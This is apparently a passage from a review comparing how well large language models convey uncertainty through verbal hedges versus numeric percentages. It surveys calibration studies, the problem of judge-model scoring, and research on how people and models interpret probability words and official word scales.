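*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, with 80 models of 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters. The models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 hard multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to law. A single prompt asked for a short explanation, the letter of the answer and a confidence figure from 0 to 100, and told the model to hedge if it was uncertain. The researchers then removed the figure and had a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, score how confident the rest of the response sounded.

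Averaged over the models, hedges had the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC, each roughly 10% better than the next-best method. But the lead is very uneven, as five of the models show:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, percentages | ECE, hedges | AUROC, percentages | AUROC, hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 15% | 0.767 | 0.457 | 0.504 | 0.683 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25% | 0.663 | 0.356 | 0.526 | 0.763 |
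| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78% | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.755 | 0.747 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 85% | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.776 | 0.741 |

Among the models that got at least three-quarters of the questions right, verbal hedges usually have an expected calibration error (ECE) about 0.01 lower than numeric confidence scores, and neither form consistently has the higher AUROC.

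Tao and colleagues explain that the smallest models did so well on AUROC because they often ignored the instructions or gave no sign of how sure they were. The judge tended to score such responses as very uncertain, and many were also wrong. The judge's scores therefore separated right answers from wrong ones largely by detecting failures to follow instructions, so the high AUROC is little evidence that the models knew when they were unsure.

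The researchers also compared each answer from Qwen3-0.6B with ten more. Agreement between the answers tracked accuracy less well than the model's hedges did, with an AUROC of 0.628 against 0.763. For the much larger Qwen3-32B, agreement did better, with an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.705 for hedges and 0.689 for percentages.

The study also dropped any response from which it couldn't extract both an answer and a confidence score. This removed 17% of responses on average, and up to 5,000 for Qwen3-0.6B. The results for weak models therefore describe only the responses that followed the format well enough to be parsed.

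Terranova and colleagues found a different order. They tested 23 versions of open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 four-option questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities had the best calibration, followed by repeated sampling, then hedges, then stated percentages. Token probabilities also discriminated best. The percentages clustered on multiples of 5, and the models sometimes expressed less than 25% confidence in the option they had just chosen, which is below the accuracy expected from random guessing.

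Both studies found hedges better calibrated than percentages, but they disagree about token probabilities, probably mainly because they measured different things under that name. Terranova and colleagues told the model to reply with only a letter and compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D, so their figure reflects the choice itself. Tao and colleagues used the length-normalised probability of the whole response, including the explanation, so their figure depends heavily on how predictable the prose is. Tao and colleagues' token-probability results also leave out Claude and DeepSeek models, which supplied no usable probabilities.

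The prompts differed too. Tao and colleagues asked for both forms at once, which ensures that the hedge and the percentage refer to the same answer, but the model writes its percentage after its explanation, so any hedge in the explanation can influence the figure. Terranova and colleagues used separate prompts, which prevents this but can produce different answers to the same question. In their results, changing the prompt raised the average ECE of the option letters' token probabilities from 0.11, when the prompt asked only for a letter, to 0.28, when it also asked for a hedge and gave five examples.

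### How the scoring of hedges affects the comparison

Unlike a percentage, a hedge such as "probably" must be converted into a number by a judge model or a table before it can be scored. A good result for hedges may therefore partly reflect the judge or the table.

In the 80-model study, the prompt told models to hedge the answer but allowed only a letter on the answer line, so a model that followed the format could hedge only in its explanation. The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, read that explanation along with the question and was told to score how certain the model sounded. But Maverick gets 79% of MMLU-Pro questions right itself, so it may have given lower scores to explanations it could tell were wrong, even if they contained no hedge.

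Tao and colleagues checked the judge with sentences such as "Laura believes it is very likely that their boss owns a blue car". The judge gave stronger phrases higher scores, as it should. But the researchers deliberately chose statements that nobody could verify, so the check doesn't test whether the judge's knowledge affects its scores on exam questions. They acknowledge that they tested the judge only on a small scale and that its general reliability is unclear.

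The examples in the judge's prompt could also lead to odd scores. An answer that names "either the first or second episode" of a series gets 0.5, while one that begins "I'm not really sure about this" and then uses "I think" and "may be" gets 0.6. An answer that avoids the question gets 0 under this prompt but 1 under a later prompt by some of the same researchers, which the previous section described.

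A fixed table of human ratings avoids the problem of a knowledgeable judge, but it can still give hedges better calibration scores. Suppose the sepsis assistant is right half the time. If it writes "95% confident" on every answer, its ECE is 0.45. If it writes "likely" on every answer and the table gives that word a value of 65%, its ECE is 0.15. Its accuracy is the same in both cases, and so is its AUROC, at 0.5. This could explain part of the hedges' lead among overconfident models, because ordinary hedges have moderate values while models' percentages tend to be high.

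### Free-text answers

Because most people don't ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options and asked five models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, 500 questions in each language. They compared hedges with the average probability of the answer's tokens, but didn't test percentages.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
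| Hedges | 0.490 | 0.405 | 0.564 | 25.1% |
| Token probabilities | 0.537 | 0.489 | 0.554 | 27.7% |

Hedges did better than numbers, but both did poorly. An assistant that wrote "25% confident" on every answer would have had a Brier score of about 0.19, less than half that of the hedges, without distinguishing between answers at all. The questions may partly explain the poor results. They came from a multiple-choice exam, and some exam questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", make no sense without their options.

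Percentages came out ahead in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, which included newer models. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* tested GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models on three sets of free-text questions, with 500 questions from each. For hedges, it used a set list of phrases and a fixed table that gave each phrase a number. It compared this with three ways of asking for percentages, and also tried averaging confidence over five sampled answers:

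| What the model writes | AUROC, one answer | ECE, one answer | AUROC, five answers | ECE, five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hedge | 0.698 | 0.254 | 0.790 | 0.146 |
| One percentage | 0.722 | 0.235 | 0.808 | 0.121 |
| Two candidate answers with percentages | 0.746 | 0.210 | 0.820 | 0.119 |
| Several candidates and "None of the above", adding up to 100% | 0.771 | 0.141 | 0.825 | 0.086 |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison, because in both the model expresses confidence in one answer, and the gap between them is small. The gap also depends on the model. With GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, a single percentage beat a hedge on both AUROC and ECE for all three sets of questions. The only cases where the hedge did better involved the smaller Qwen3 models. This fits the 80-model study, where hedges had their largest lead among the weakest models.

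Dividing confidence among several answers improves percentages more than hedges. An assistant that must split 100% among sepsis, a virus and a drug reaction has to lower one share to raise another. Hedges don't have to add up to anything, so "probably sepsis" and "probably a virus" can appear together without an obvious error. Sampling five answers helped even more, raising the AUROC of hedges by 0.09, almost four times the gap between a hedge and a single percentage.

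Duan and colleagues scored models' hedges using their table of human ratings, then tested whether the scores predicted correctness. Across GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, the AUROC was above chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. On science questions, the AUROC for GPT-4o's hedges was 4.7 percentage points higher than for a measure based on token probabilities and 5.6 points higher than for semantic entropy. However, the token-based measure did better in many of the other combinations.

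The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where its AUROC was 0.41. By the human table, its wrong answers there tended to sound more confident than its right ones. That score still contains some information, since reversing the order of all the hedges would give 0.59. Much of VOCAL's improvement, to about 0.6, could therefore have come from correcting the order. Duan and colleagues didn't compare hedges with stated percentages, so their results show that hedges can be informative but not that they are more informative than numbers.

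### Hedges that nobody asked for

In all these comparisons, researchers asked the model to express its confidence, but most users don't. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, no instruction except to answer accurately and concisely. The models answered 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and one missing a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

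Two human raters then coded the wording of the answers. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. But the models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so most pairs of answers sounded equally confident. As a result, hedging separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56.

When a question was missing a detail, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52.0% of those guesses were wrong, compared with 39.1% of their answers to complete questions. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong guesses and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. A user would have had little warning from the wording that the model had filled in the missing detail.

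Using human raters doesn't remove the measurement problem either. The two raters at first agreed only moderately about which answers contained hedges, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. After rereading the definitions and coding the answers again, they agreed on every answer both rated.

### Calibration without discrimination

The form with the lower ECE isn't always better at identifying wrong answers. GPT-5-mini's percentages illustrate this on two of the question sets in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*:

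| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, a conversation about a passage | 95.6% | 0.010 | 0.682 |
| HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts | 62.4% | 0.118 | 0.831 |

The model was nearly always right on CoQA, so it could be almost perfectly calibrated by sounding sure nearly all the time. Its percentages were less accurate on HotpotQA but much more useful for deciding which answers to check.

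Training can also lower a model's ECE without raising its AUROC. Wang and colleagues found this when they trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from the previous section that penalises misjudged confidence. The trained model's confidence also responded weakly to difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

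When a hospital with a record of past cases chooses between percentages and hedges, discrimination matters more than calibration. The hospital can correct percentages that are too high by comparing them with outcomes, but a correction that keeps their order can't improve the AUROC. Hedges are more flexible because a table fitted to the record can reorder the phrases, as it did for GPT-4o on school mathematics. Without such a record, the hospital can't correct either form this way, so calibration matters just as much as discrimination.

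Percentages could separate right answers from wrong ones better than words do because they allow finer distinctions, but models seldom use the extra values. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) asked two models to rate their confidence in translations and found at most 11 different numeric values, compared with six labels on the verbal scale. Small models' stated confidence may barely separate right answers from wrong ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes models whose stated confidence was near chance, while simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions.

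### Confidence as willingness to commit

Words and figures may perform similarly because they come from the same internal signal. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this in two stages. First, a model answered a multiple-choice question and rated its confidence, either on a scale of ten labels or from 0 to 100. Later it was shown its answer again and had to either give it to a user or say "I don't know". The model had not been told about this decision when it rated its confidence.

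Across four models without written reasoning and two sets of questions, the AUROCs for predicting whether the answer was right were:

| Confidence measure | AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|
| Labels | 0.53 to 0.65 |
| Figures from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 |
| Token probabilities | 0.62 to 0.80 |

Verbal labels and numeric figures were about equally weak at tracking accuracy. Gemma 4 31B wrote "100" more than 98% of the time on one set of questions, so its figures could barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Both forms were usually better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer than whether the answer was correct, by up to 0.26 for labels and 0.25 for figures. Token probabilities did not consistently predict one better than the other.

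That difference alone doesn't prove much. If a model declines to answer whenever its confidence is below some level, its confidence will predict that decision better than it predicts whether the answer is correct, even if it is an honest estimate of being right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the labels and figures that token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted the decision, but it predicted correctness at close to chance. The same pattern appeared in four reasoning models.

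This suggests that changing "80%" to "likely" won't help much, because either one may reflect how readily the model commits to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. But the labels came from a fixed scale, so the result may not apply to hedges a model writes freely in its answer.

### Frontier models

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of hedges and percentages on the strongest models of late 2026. The closest tests cover only percentages.

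In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability of success for each. The researchers excluded 13 after an audit, and the model attempted the other 87. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714. The test was hard because the model had already left out the problems it thought it would probably fail, so this is a fairly good result.

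Overconfidence remains a problem on more ordinary questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. In one condition, 123 answers in that range had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. Fable 5's stated confidence varied more.

These models' hedges could track their accuracy better or worse than their percentages do. Results from older, weaker models are a poor guide, because the hedges' advantage over percentages shrank or disappeared as models became more accurate. A direct test would need free-text questions, prompts that ask for hedges and percentages both separately and together, and a way of scoring hedges that can't be influenced by knowledge of the right answer.

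## What probability words mean to people and to models

A hedge that tracks a model's accuracy can still mislead a reader who attaches a different probability to the word. If the sepsis assistant writes "unlikely" for patients with a 12% risk and the clinician takes the word to mean 3%, the clinician will underestimate the danger even if the assistant judged it well.

### How people read probability phrases

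The numbers people assign to probability phrases vary much more between individuals than between group averages. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected average numerical readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies, whose participants were mainly students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies, even though researchers asked the questions in different ways. Mosteller and Youtz concluded that these expressions might be suitable for an official code.

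The exception was "possible". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reports that some people take it to mean a probability near zero and others a probability near 50%, so its average of about 37% describes few people's reading. A doctor who writes that sepsis is "possible" might mean only that nothing has ruled it out, or might be seriously worried.

People's readings of other phrases vary a lot too. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked 94 people to put numbers on 14 phrases, in steps of five percentage points. Two people picked at random gave the same number for a phrase only about 18% of the time. Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019), in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, also found large variation among 881 Dutch speakers, including statisticians.

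Even the averages can differ greatly between groups of people. The mean readings of "unlikely" and "likely" below come from three sources: *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues), an earlier study of climate sentences by David Budescu and colleagues, and *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019).

| Study | What people read | "Unlikely" | "Likely" |
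|---|---|---|---|
| Wintle and colleagues | The phrase alone | 22% | 75% |
| Wintle and colleagues | Sentences from intelligence reports | 29% | 73% |
| Budescu and colleagues | Sentences from IPCC reports | 44% | 54% |
| Collins and Mandel | A forecast about a share price | 48% | 63% |

Many participants in the second and third rows could also look up an official definition of the words. Differences between the samples probably explain part of the difference in results. Wintle and colleagues recruited people who had signed up to hear more about a research project, while Collins and Mandel used a commercial online panel. Some panel members may have answered 50 because they had no number in mind.

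The number people attach to a probability phrase also depends on context. Belem and colleagues cite experiments in which readings changed with an event's severity and its base rate, meaning how common the event is. A "slight chance" of snow may suggest a higher number in January than in May, and people may read the same phrase differently for an infection than for a death. Wintle and colleagues cite a study of weather forecasters who had learned to tie particular phrases to particular numbers, but whose readings still varied with context as much as other people's. A fixed table that gives each hedge one number, like those researchers use to score models, doesn't account for these differences.

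People disagree more about what negative phrases mean than about what positive ones mean. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, the standard deviation of people's best estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". The researchers suggest that people notice events that happen more than events that don't, and so get less practice at judging unlikely ones.

"Likely" and "unlikely" aren't always equally far from 50% either. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* that positive phrases were usually closer to 50% than their negative counterparts. In Mosteller and Youtz's data, the average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, so a reader who takes "likely" to mean 70% may take "unlikely" to mean 15% instead of 30%. The asymmetry is much smaller in the first row of the table, where the two add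 up to 97%.

### Phrases that point towards or away from an event

"There is a small chance of sepsis" and "sepsis is unlikely" can both describe a 12% risk, but the first sounds like a reason to order a blood test and the second like a reason not to. The phrases differ in what psychologists call directionality, which is whether a phrase draws attention to the event happening (positive) or not happening (negative).

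Directionality can change decisions even when people attach the same number to two phrases. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" that it would help as when told its effect was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same numeric probability.

Even a low numeric probability tends to draw attention to the event happening, because "a 12% chance of sepsis" mentions only sepsis occurring. In this respect, "12%" is closer to "a small chance" than to "unlikely", which draws attention to the event not happening. Software that replaces "12%" with "unlikely" may therefore change the advice a clinician hears, even if the clinician correctly guesses the original number.

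Collins and Mandel tested how probability words and numbers affect an adviser's credibility, in experiments with 258 and 601 people. Participants imagined asking a financial adviser about a company's shares. The adviser said that a large rise was "unlikely" or "likely", or gave a chance of about 20% or 70% (25% or 75% in the second experiment). Participants then imagined acting on the forecast, learned what the shares had done, and rated the forecast's accuracy, the credit or blame the adviser deserved, and their future trust in the adviser.

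When advisers gave a high probability that shares would rise, using a word or a number made no difference to their credibility. When they gave a low probability, those who used a number kept more credibility if the shares rose, while those who said "unlikely" gained more if the shares fell.

Collins and Mandel explain this by the recommendation each forecast implies. "Unlikely to rise" sounds like advice not to buy, so the adviser gets more credit if that turns out well and more blame if it doesn't. "A 20% chance of rising" is more ambiguous, since it could be an attractive chance if most shares have a lower one. Participants rated "unlikely" as clearer about what to do than about how probable the rise was, and rated the low number the other way round. (One sentence in the paper's results says that low numbers gave clearer recommendations than "unlikely" did. It contradicts the paper's own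 abstract and discussion, and is probably a mistake.)

Participants in the second experiment took "unlikely" to mean 48% on average, so reading the word as well below 20% can't explain why people blamed the adviser more.

Participants also paid little attention to how accurate the probability had been. Once Collins and Mandel accounted for whether the implied recommendation had worked out, the distance between the forecast and the outcome had almost no further relationship with credibility. If even a perfectly calibrated sepsis assistant called every 12% risk "unlikely", clinicians might remember its advice as bad in the cases where the patient did have sepsis.

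Collins and Mandel recommend separating forecasts from advice, giving the forecast as a number and the advice as a reasoned argument. An AI assistant could write that a patient has a 12% chance of sepsis, and then that this is high enough to justify a blood test. A clinician could then disagree with the advice without doubting the probability.

### How models read the same phrases

Language models rank probability phrases in the same order as people do but often assign them somewhat higher numbers. Petridis and colleagues gave 19 models 11 phrases, one at a time and with no surrounding sentence, and asked for a number from 0 to 100. They repeated each question ten times. The models ranged from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared the models' numbers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people.

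The models agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most from people, and from each other, on "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The models' averages for opposite phrases were also closer to adding up to 100%:

| Pair of phrases | Sum for models | Sum for people |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible and certain | 99.9% | 98% |
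| Very unlikely and very likely | 95.7% | 93% |
| Improbable and probable | 91.3% | 84% |
| Unlikely and likely | 95.7% | 85% |

This could make models look more consistent than people, but the human figures come from studies published in 1990 or earlier. In the study by Wintle and colleagues, participants' averages for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 97%, so they were as consistent as the models on that pair. Petridis and colleagues accept that people's readings may have changed since the older studies.

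They also tested whether models raise the probabilities for negative phrases more than for positive ones. The difference averaged about 2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, and they call it suggestive. Their abstract is less cautious and describes a systematic upward bias for negative phrases.

The main test by Petridis and colleagues measured the probabilities that models assign to words they are given, such as "unlikely". They conclude that if a model takes "unlikely" to mean a higher probability than people do, a patient whose chatbot calls a side effect "unlikely" will infer a lower risk than the chatbot's estimate. This assumes that the model uses the word the same way in its own answers, which it may not.

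Asking the models to explain their numbers made most of them more consistent but didn't bring their numbers closer to people's. It also caused errors in two of the smaller models. GPT-5.4-nano sometimes rated "impossible" at 50%, and at least once at 90%. When gpt-oss-20b had to rate "almost certain", it sometimes rated how likely anybody was to type the prompt instead, and answered 1%.

A study in the journal *npj Complexity* reached a less favourable conclusion about how well models match people. Its co-author, Kejriwal (2026), writes in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* that models and people agree on extremes such as "impossible" but differ sharply on words such as "maybe". For example, a model might use "likely" for an 80% probability while a reader assumes about 65%. The models' estimates also often became more rigid when a prompt said "she" instead of "he",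 a detail that should be irrelevant.

The two studies are compatible, since a model can rank phrases correctly and still differ from people by 15 points on some of them. Correct ranking is enough to compare two patients, but not to compare one patient with a treatment threshold.

### From number to word and back

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model's use of phrases was consistent with its reading of them:

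1. They gave the model a number between 0 and 100 and asked for the word or short phrase that best described it.
2. In a separate request, they gave the model that phrase and asked for a number.
3. They took the difference between the two numbers as the error.

If a model turned 12% into "unlikely" and then read "unlikely" as 20%, the error would be 8 percentage points. Each model converted 30 randomly drawn numbers into words and back, five times each, for a total of 150 attempts.

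Some error is unavoidable because a model with few phrases has to use the same one for many numbers. If its phrases correspond to $k$ evenly spaced values, each phrase covers a band $100/k$ points wide. A number picked at random from a band is on average a quarter of the band's width from its middle, so the average error is at least $25/k$ points. With five phrases, that minimum is 5 points. A model that answers "even chance" to everything has an average error of 25 points.

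| Model | Different values it gave back | Smallest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Four of the 19 models did worse than answering "even chance" every time, and Mistral-7B's results were statistically indistinguishable from random pairing. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same developer and tended to choose their words more consistently. GPT-5.4 nearly always picked the same phrase for the same number, while Gemma 4 8B used about three different phrases in five attempts.

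An average error of 4.5 percentage points is small for a general impression but large for the sepsis decision. For example, one AI system could summarize a 12% risk in words and another could interpret those words as 7.5%, which is below the 10% treatment threshold.

The test also does not measure whether people would understand the model. A model that used "unlikely" to mean 80%, and read it as 80%, would have no error.

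### Models that mix in their own beliefs

A model that reads someone else's hedge may confuse that person's confidence with its own. Belem and colleagues tested this by giving models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asking how probable the speaker thought the statement was. Some statements were impossible to check, such as one about how many pets the speaker's boss has, and others were true or false general-knowledge claims.

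On the uncheckable statements, seven of the ten models matched the human answers better than the average person did. On general knowledge, all ten models agreed with people less, with scores falling by 4.3 points on average, compared with 0.9 points for people themselves.

The errors varied with the models' own knowledge. The six best models gave the same phrases numbers that averaged 7 points lower when the statement was false than when it was true, although the speaker's confidence was the same. The difference reached 49.5 points for "possible", the phrase whose meaning is least settled. When Belem and colleagues repeated the test with 400 school science statements, nine of the ten models again interpreted the phrases differently for true and false statements, with differences of 6 to 17 points.

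As an example of how this affects writing, they also asked ChatGPT for headlines about two invented studies, each of which had found something "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity causes climate change, but that the other study "suggests" a "possible link" between early vaccination and autism.

When the model weakens the headline about vaccines, it changes what the scientists said without telling the reader. Many readers would prefer the weaker headline because the claim is false, but a better summary would report the scientists' confidence accurately and then explain that other evidence contradicts them. The same habit could do harm in a hospital. If a doctor's note says sepsis is "probable" and the assistant's own estimate is low, its summary might say "possible", and the next shift would miss the doctor's warning.

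The finding is further reason to suspect that the judge in the 80-model comparison of hedges and percentages scored answers partly on whether it could recognize them as correct.

Belem and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones may do better. The 2026 study by Petridis and colleagues doesn't show whether they do, because it presented each phrase without a speaker or a statement for the models to have beliefs about.

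### Hedges in seven languages

Readings also differ between languages. Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write answers with varying degrees of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. They selected 80 answers per language and asked ten native speakers of each language to give the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to each answer being right.

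Italian and Hindi speakers rated the least confident phrases higher than speakers of most other languages did, and Japanese speakers rated the most confident ones lower. Across all 80 answers, the average range was 47% to 69% in Italian, 39% to 61% in English and 34% to 60% in Japanese.

These differences may not come entirely from the languages. GPT-5 mini wrote a separate set of phrases for each language, so the Italian phrases may have been stronger than the Japanese ones. Each language also had seven to ten usable raters, so a few unusual people could affect the result.

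An English table of hedges may not work in translation. Kejriwal reports that models' estimates often shifted when the researchers prompted them in Chinese instead of English. This isn't necessarily a fault in the models, because phrases such as "probable" may mean different things in the two languages, as Belem and colleagues point out.

Terranova and colleagues represent each hedge by a distribution because a single number doesn't show how much readers disagree. Suppose half of readers take a hedge to mean 10% and the other half 70%. The average is 40%, the same as for a hedge that everyone takes to mean 40%, but only the second hedge reliably conveys 40% to a reader.

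They used Beta distributions, which are curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters. If rater $i$ gave a range from $l_i$ to $u_i$, and $F(x)$ is the share of the curve that lies below $x$, the fitting procedure looks for the parameters that maximise

$$\sum_i \log\bigl[F(u_i) - F(l_i)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the share of the curve inside that rater's range. The logarithm heavily penalises a curve with almost no share inside one rater's range, so the fitted curve has to account for every rater.

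A Beta distribution works well for a phrase with one typical meaning and some spread. It can't represent a phrase like "possible", which some readers place near zero and others near 50%, because it can have two peaks only at the ends of the scale. Most hedges in the study didn't have this problem, since the raters' ranges formed one continuous block for 89% of them. Among the other 11%, a single unusual rater often caused the gap.

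Genuine disagreement among raters was more common in Japanese. For example, some raters took the double hedge in a phrase meaning "I can't assert it, but it may be A" to express almost no confidence, while others took it to express low to moderate confidence.

The distributions probably understate disagreement, because Terranova and colleagues excluded raters who gave a minimum below 40% to a very confident phrase or a maximum above 60% to a very doubtful one. This removes careless raters, but also anyone who sincerely reads the phrases in an unusual way. A public chatbot will have users of both kinds.

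### Official word scales

Governments and scientific bodies have tried to remove the ambiguity by defining the words, as Kent did in the 1950s. The US intelligence standard, ICD 203, uses seven terms: "almost no chance", "very unlikely", "unlikely", "roughly even chance", "likely", "very likely" and "almost certainly". Each has a numeric range, such as 5% to 20% for "very unlikely" and 55% to 80% for "likely".

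The IPCC's ranges for probability words overlap. "Unlikely" means anything below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1%. "Likely" means anything above 66%, "very likely" above 90% and "virtually certain" above 99%. The IPCC intends "likely" to include everything up to 100%, but Wintle and colleagues point out that readers can't easily tell whether it does or stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins.

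The scales also disagree with each other. This is the most specific term that each one offers for four probabilities:

| Probability | ICD 203 | IPCC | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Almost no chance | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| 12% | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 70% | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| 85% | Very likely | Likely | Likely |

A language model was presumably trained on documents that follow each of these scales, along with far more text that follows none. A developer who wants a model to use one of these scales has to specify it and make sure readers know which one it is.

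A scale can also conflict with ordinary usage. Guidelines for describing medicines reserve "common" for side effects that affect 1% to 10% of patients. In a 2004 experiment by Knapp, Raynor and Berry, patients who read that constipation was a "common" side effect estimated, on average, that it would affect 34% of people.

One remedy is to base the definitions on how people already use the words. Researchers ask many people for their best estimate of the probability each phrase means, then place the boundary between two neighbouring phrases at the number that people assign to both equally often. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) reports that a scale built from people's readings communicated more effectively than the IPCC's. But even the best boundaries fit only the typical reader, and they can't help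 someone who reads "unlikely" as 45% and never looks at the definition.

### Showing the number beside the word

Most people don't look up definitions. Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what probabilities the writers had in mind. One group saw the sentences without definitions. The other groups could find the ICD 203 ranges in a linked table, in a pop-up that appeared when they hovered over the phrase, or in brackets within the sentence.

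| Where the range appeared | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a linked table | 39% | 64% |
| In a pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets | 66% | 82% |

Wintle and colleagues calculated the overlap by dividing the length the two ranges shared by the total length they covered. Someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15%, against an official 5% to 20%, shared 10 points out of 19 and scored 53%. This measure gives lower scores to people who are more precise than the scale. A reader who took "even chance" to mean 45% to 55%, on a scale that defines it as 40% to 60%, would score only 50%. The last column of the table doesn't have this problem and gives the same order.

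Only 47% of the people with the linked table opened it, and they did so for about two of the eight sentences. Even among those people, the overlap was only 44%. Brackets worked better mainly because people could see them without doing anything.

Mandel and Irwin added a condition missing from earlier experiments, in which people saw only numbers. Their 1,202 participants first saw NATO's scale and then read a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast described an outcome as "likely", as "likely (namely, there is a 60% - 90% chance)", or only as having "a 60% - 90% chance". Other participants saw the equivalent forecasts for "unlikely" (10% to 40%).

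| Format | Best estimates inside NATO's range | Answers of about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 40% | 37% |
| Words and numbers | 69% | 9% |
| Numbers | 69% | 6% |

Numbers alone worked as well as numbers and words together, so adding the words didn't improve people's understanding of the probability. With words alone, the median answer was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", even though participants had seen the definitions moments earlier. About 11% of them answered 50% and also gave 50% as both the lowest and highest possible value, which suggests that some people don't translate probability words into numbers.

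The scenario may have exaggerated the problem. The forecast was about whether half of the civilians would survive or die, and some people could have answered 50% because they had just read "half". That can't be the whole explanation, because participants in Collins and Mandel's second experiment put "unlikely" at 48% in a scenario that didn't mention half. Numbers also still had an advantage when Mandel and Irwin excluded everyone who had answered about 50%.

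The result for numbers is less impressive than it looks, because 31% of these participants didn't give a figure inside the range even though it was in front of them. Some were probably careless, and others may have given their own opinion instead of the analyst's. The experiment shows that numbers convey a probability better than words do, but it doesn't show that people then make better decisions.

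Replacing numbers with defined words doesn't obviously help readers who are bad with numbers, though organisations often defend words on those grounds. In both experiments, people with weaker number skills also agreed less with the official scales. Habit and convenience may better explain why organisations use words. Mandel and Irwin describe a long-standing paradox in which people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers. Wintle and colleagues recount how the habit changed in a Canadian intelligence unit, which started adding figures to its phrases between 2004 and 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its members resisted at first, partly because they feared that numbers would look like scientific measurements, but they got used to it.

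Combining words and numbers has its own drawbacks. Mandel and Irwin cite a 2016 experiment by Knapp and colleagues on the risks of a cancer treatment. People who read "common" together with "up to 1 in 10" overestimated the risk far more than people who read only "up to 1 in 10". Readers apparently still gave the word its everyday meaning despite the number beside it.

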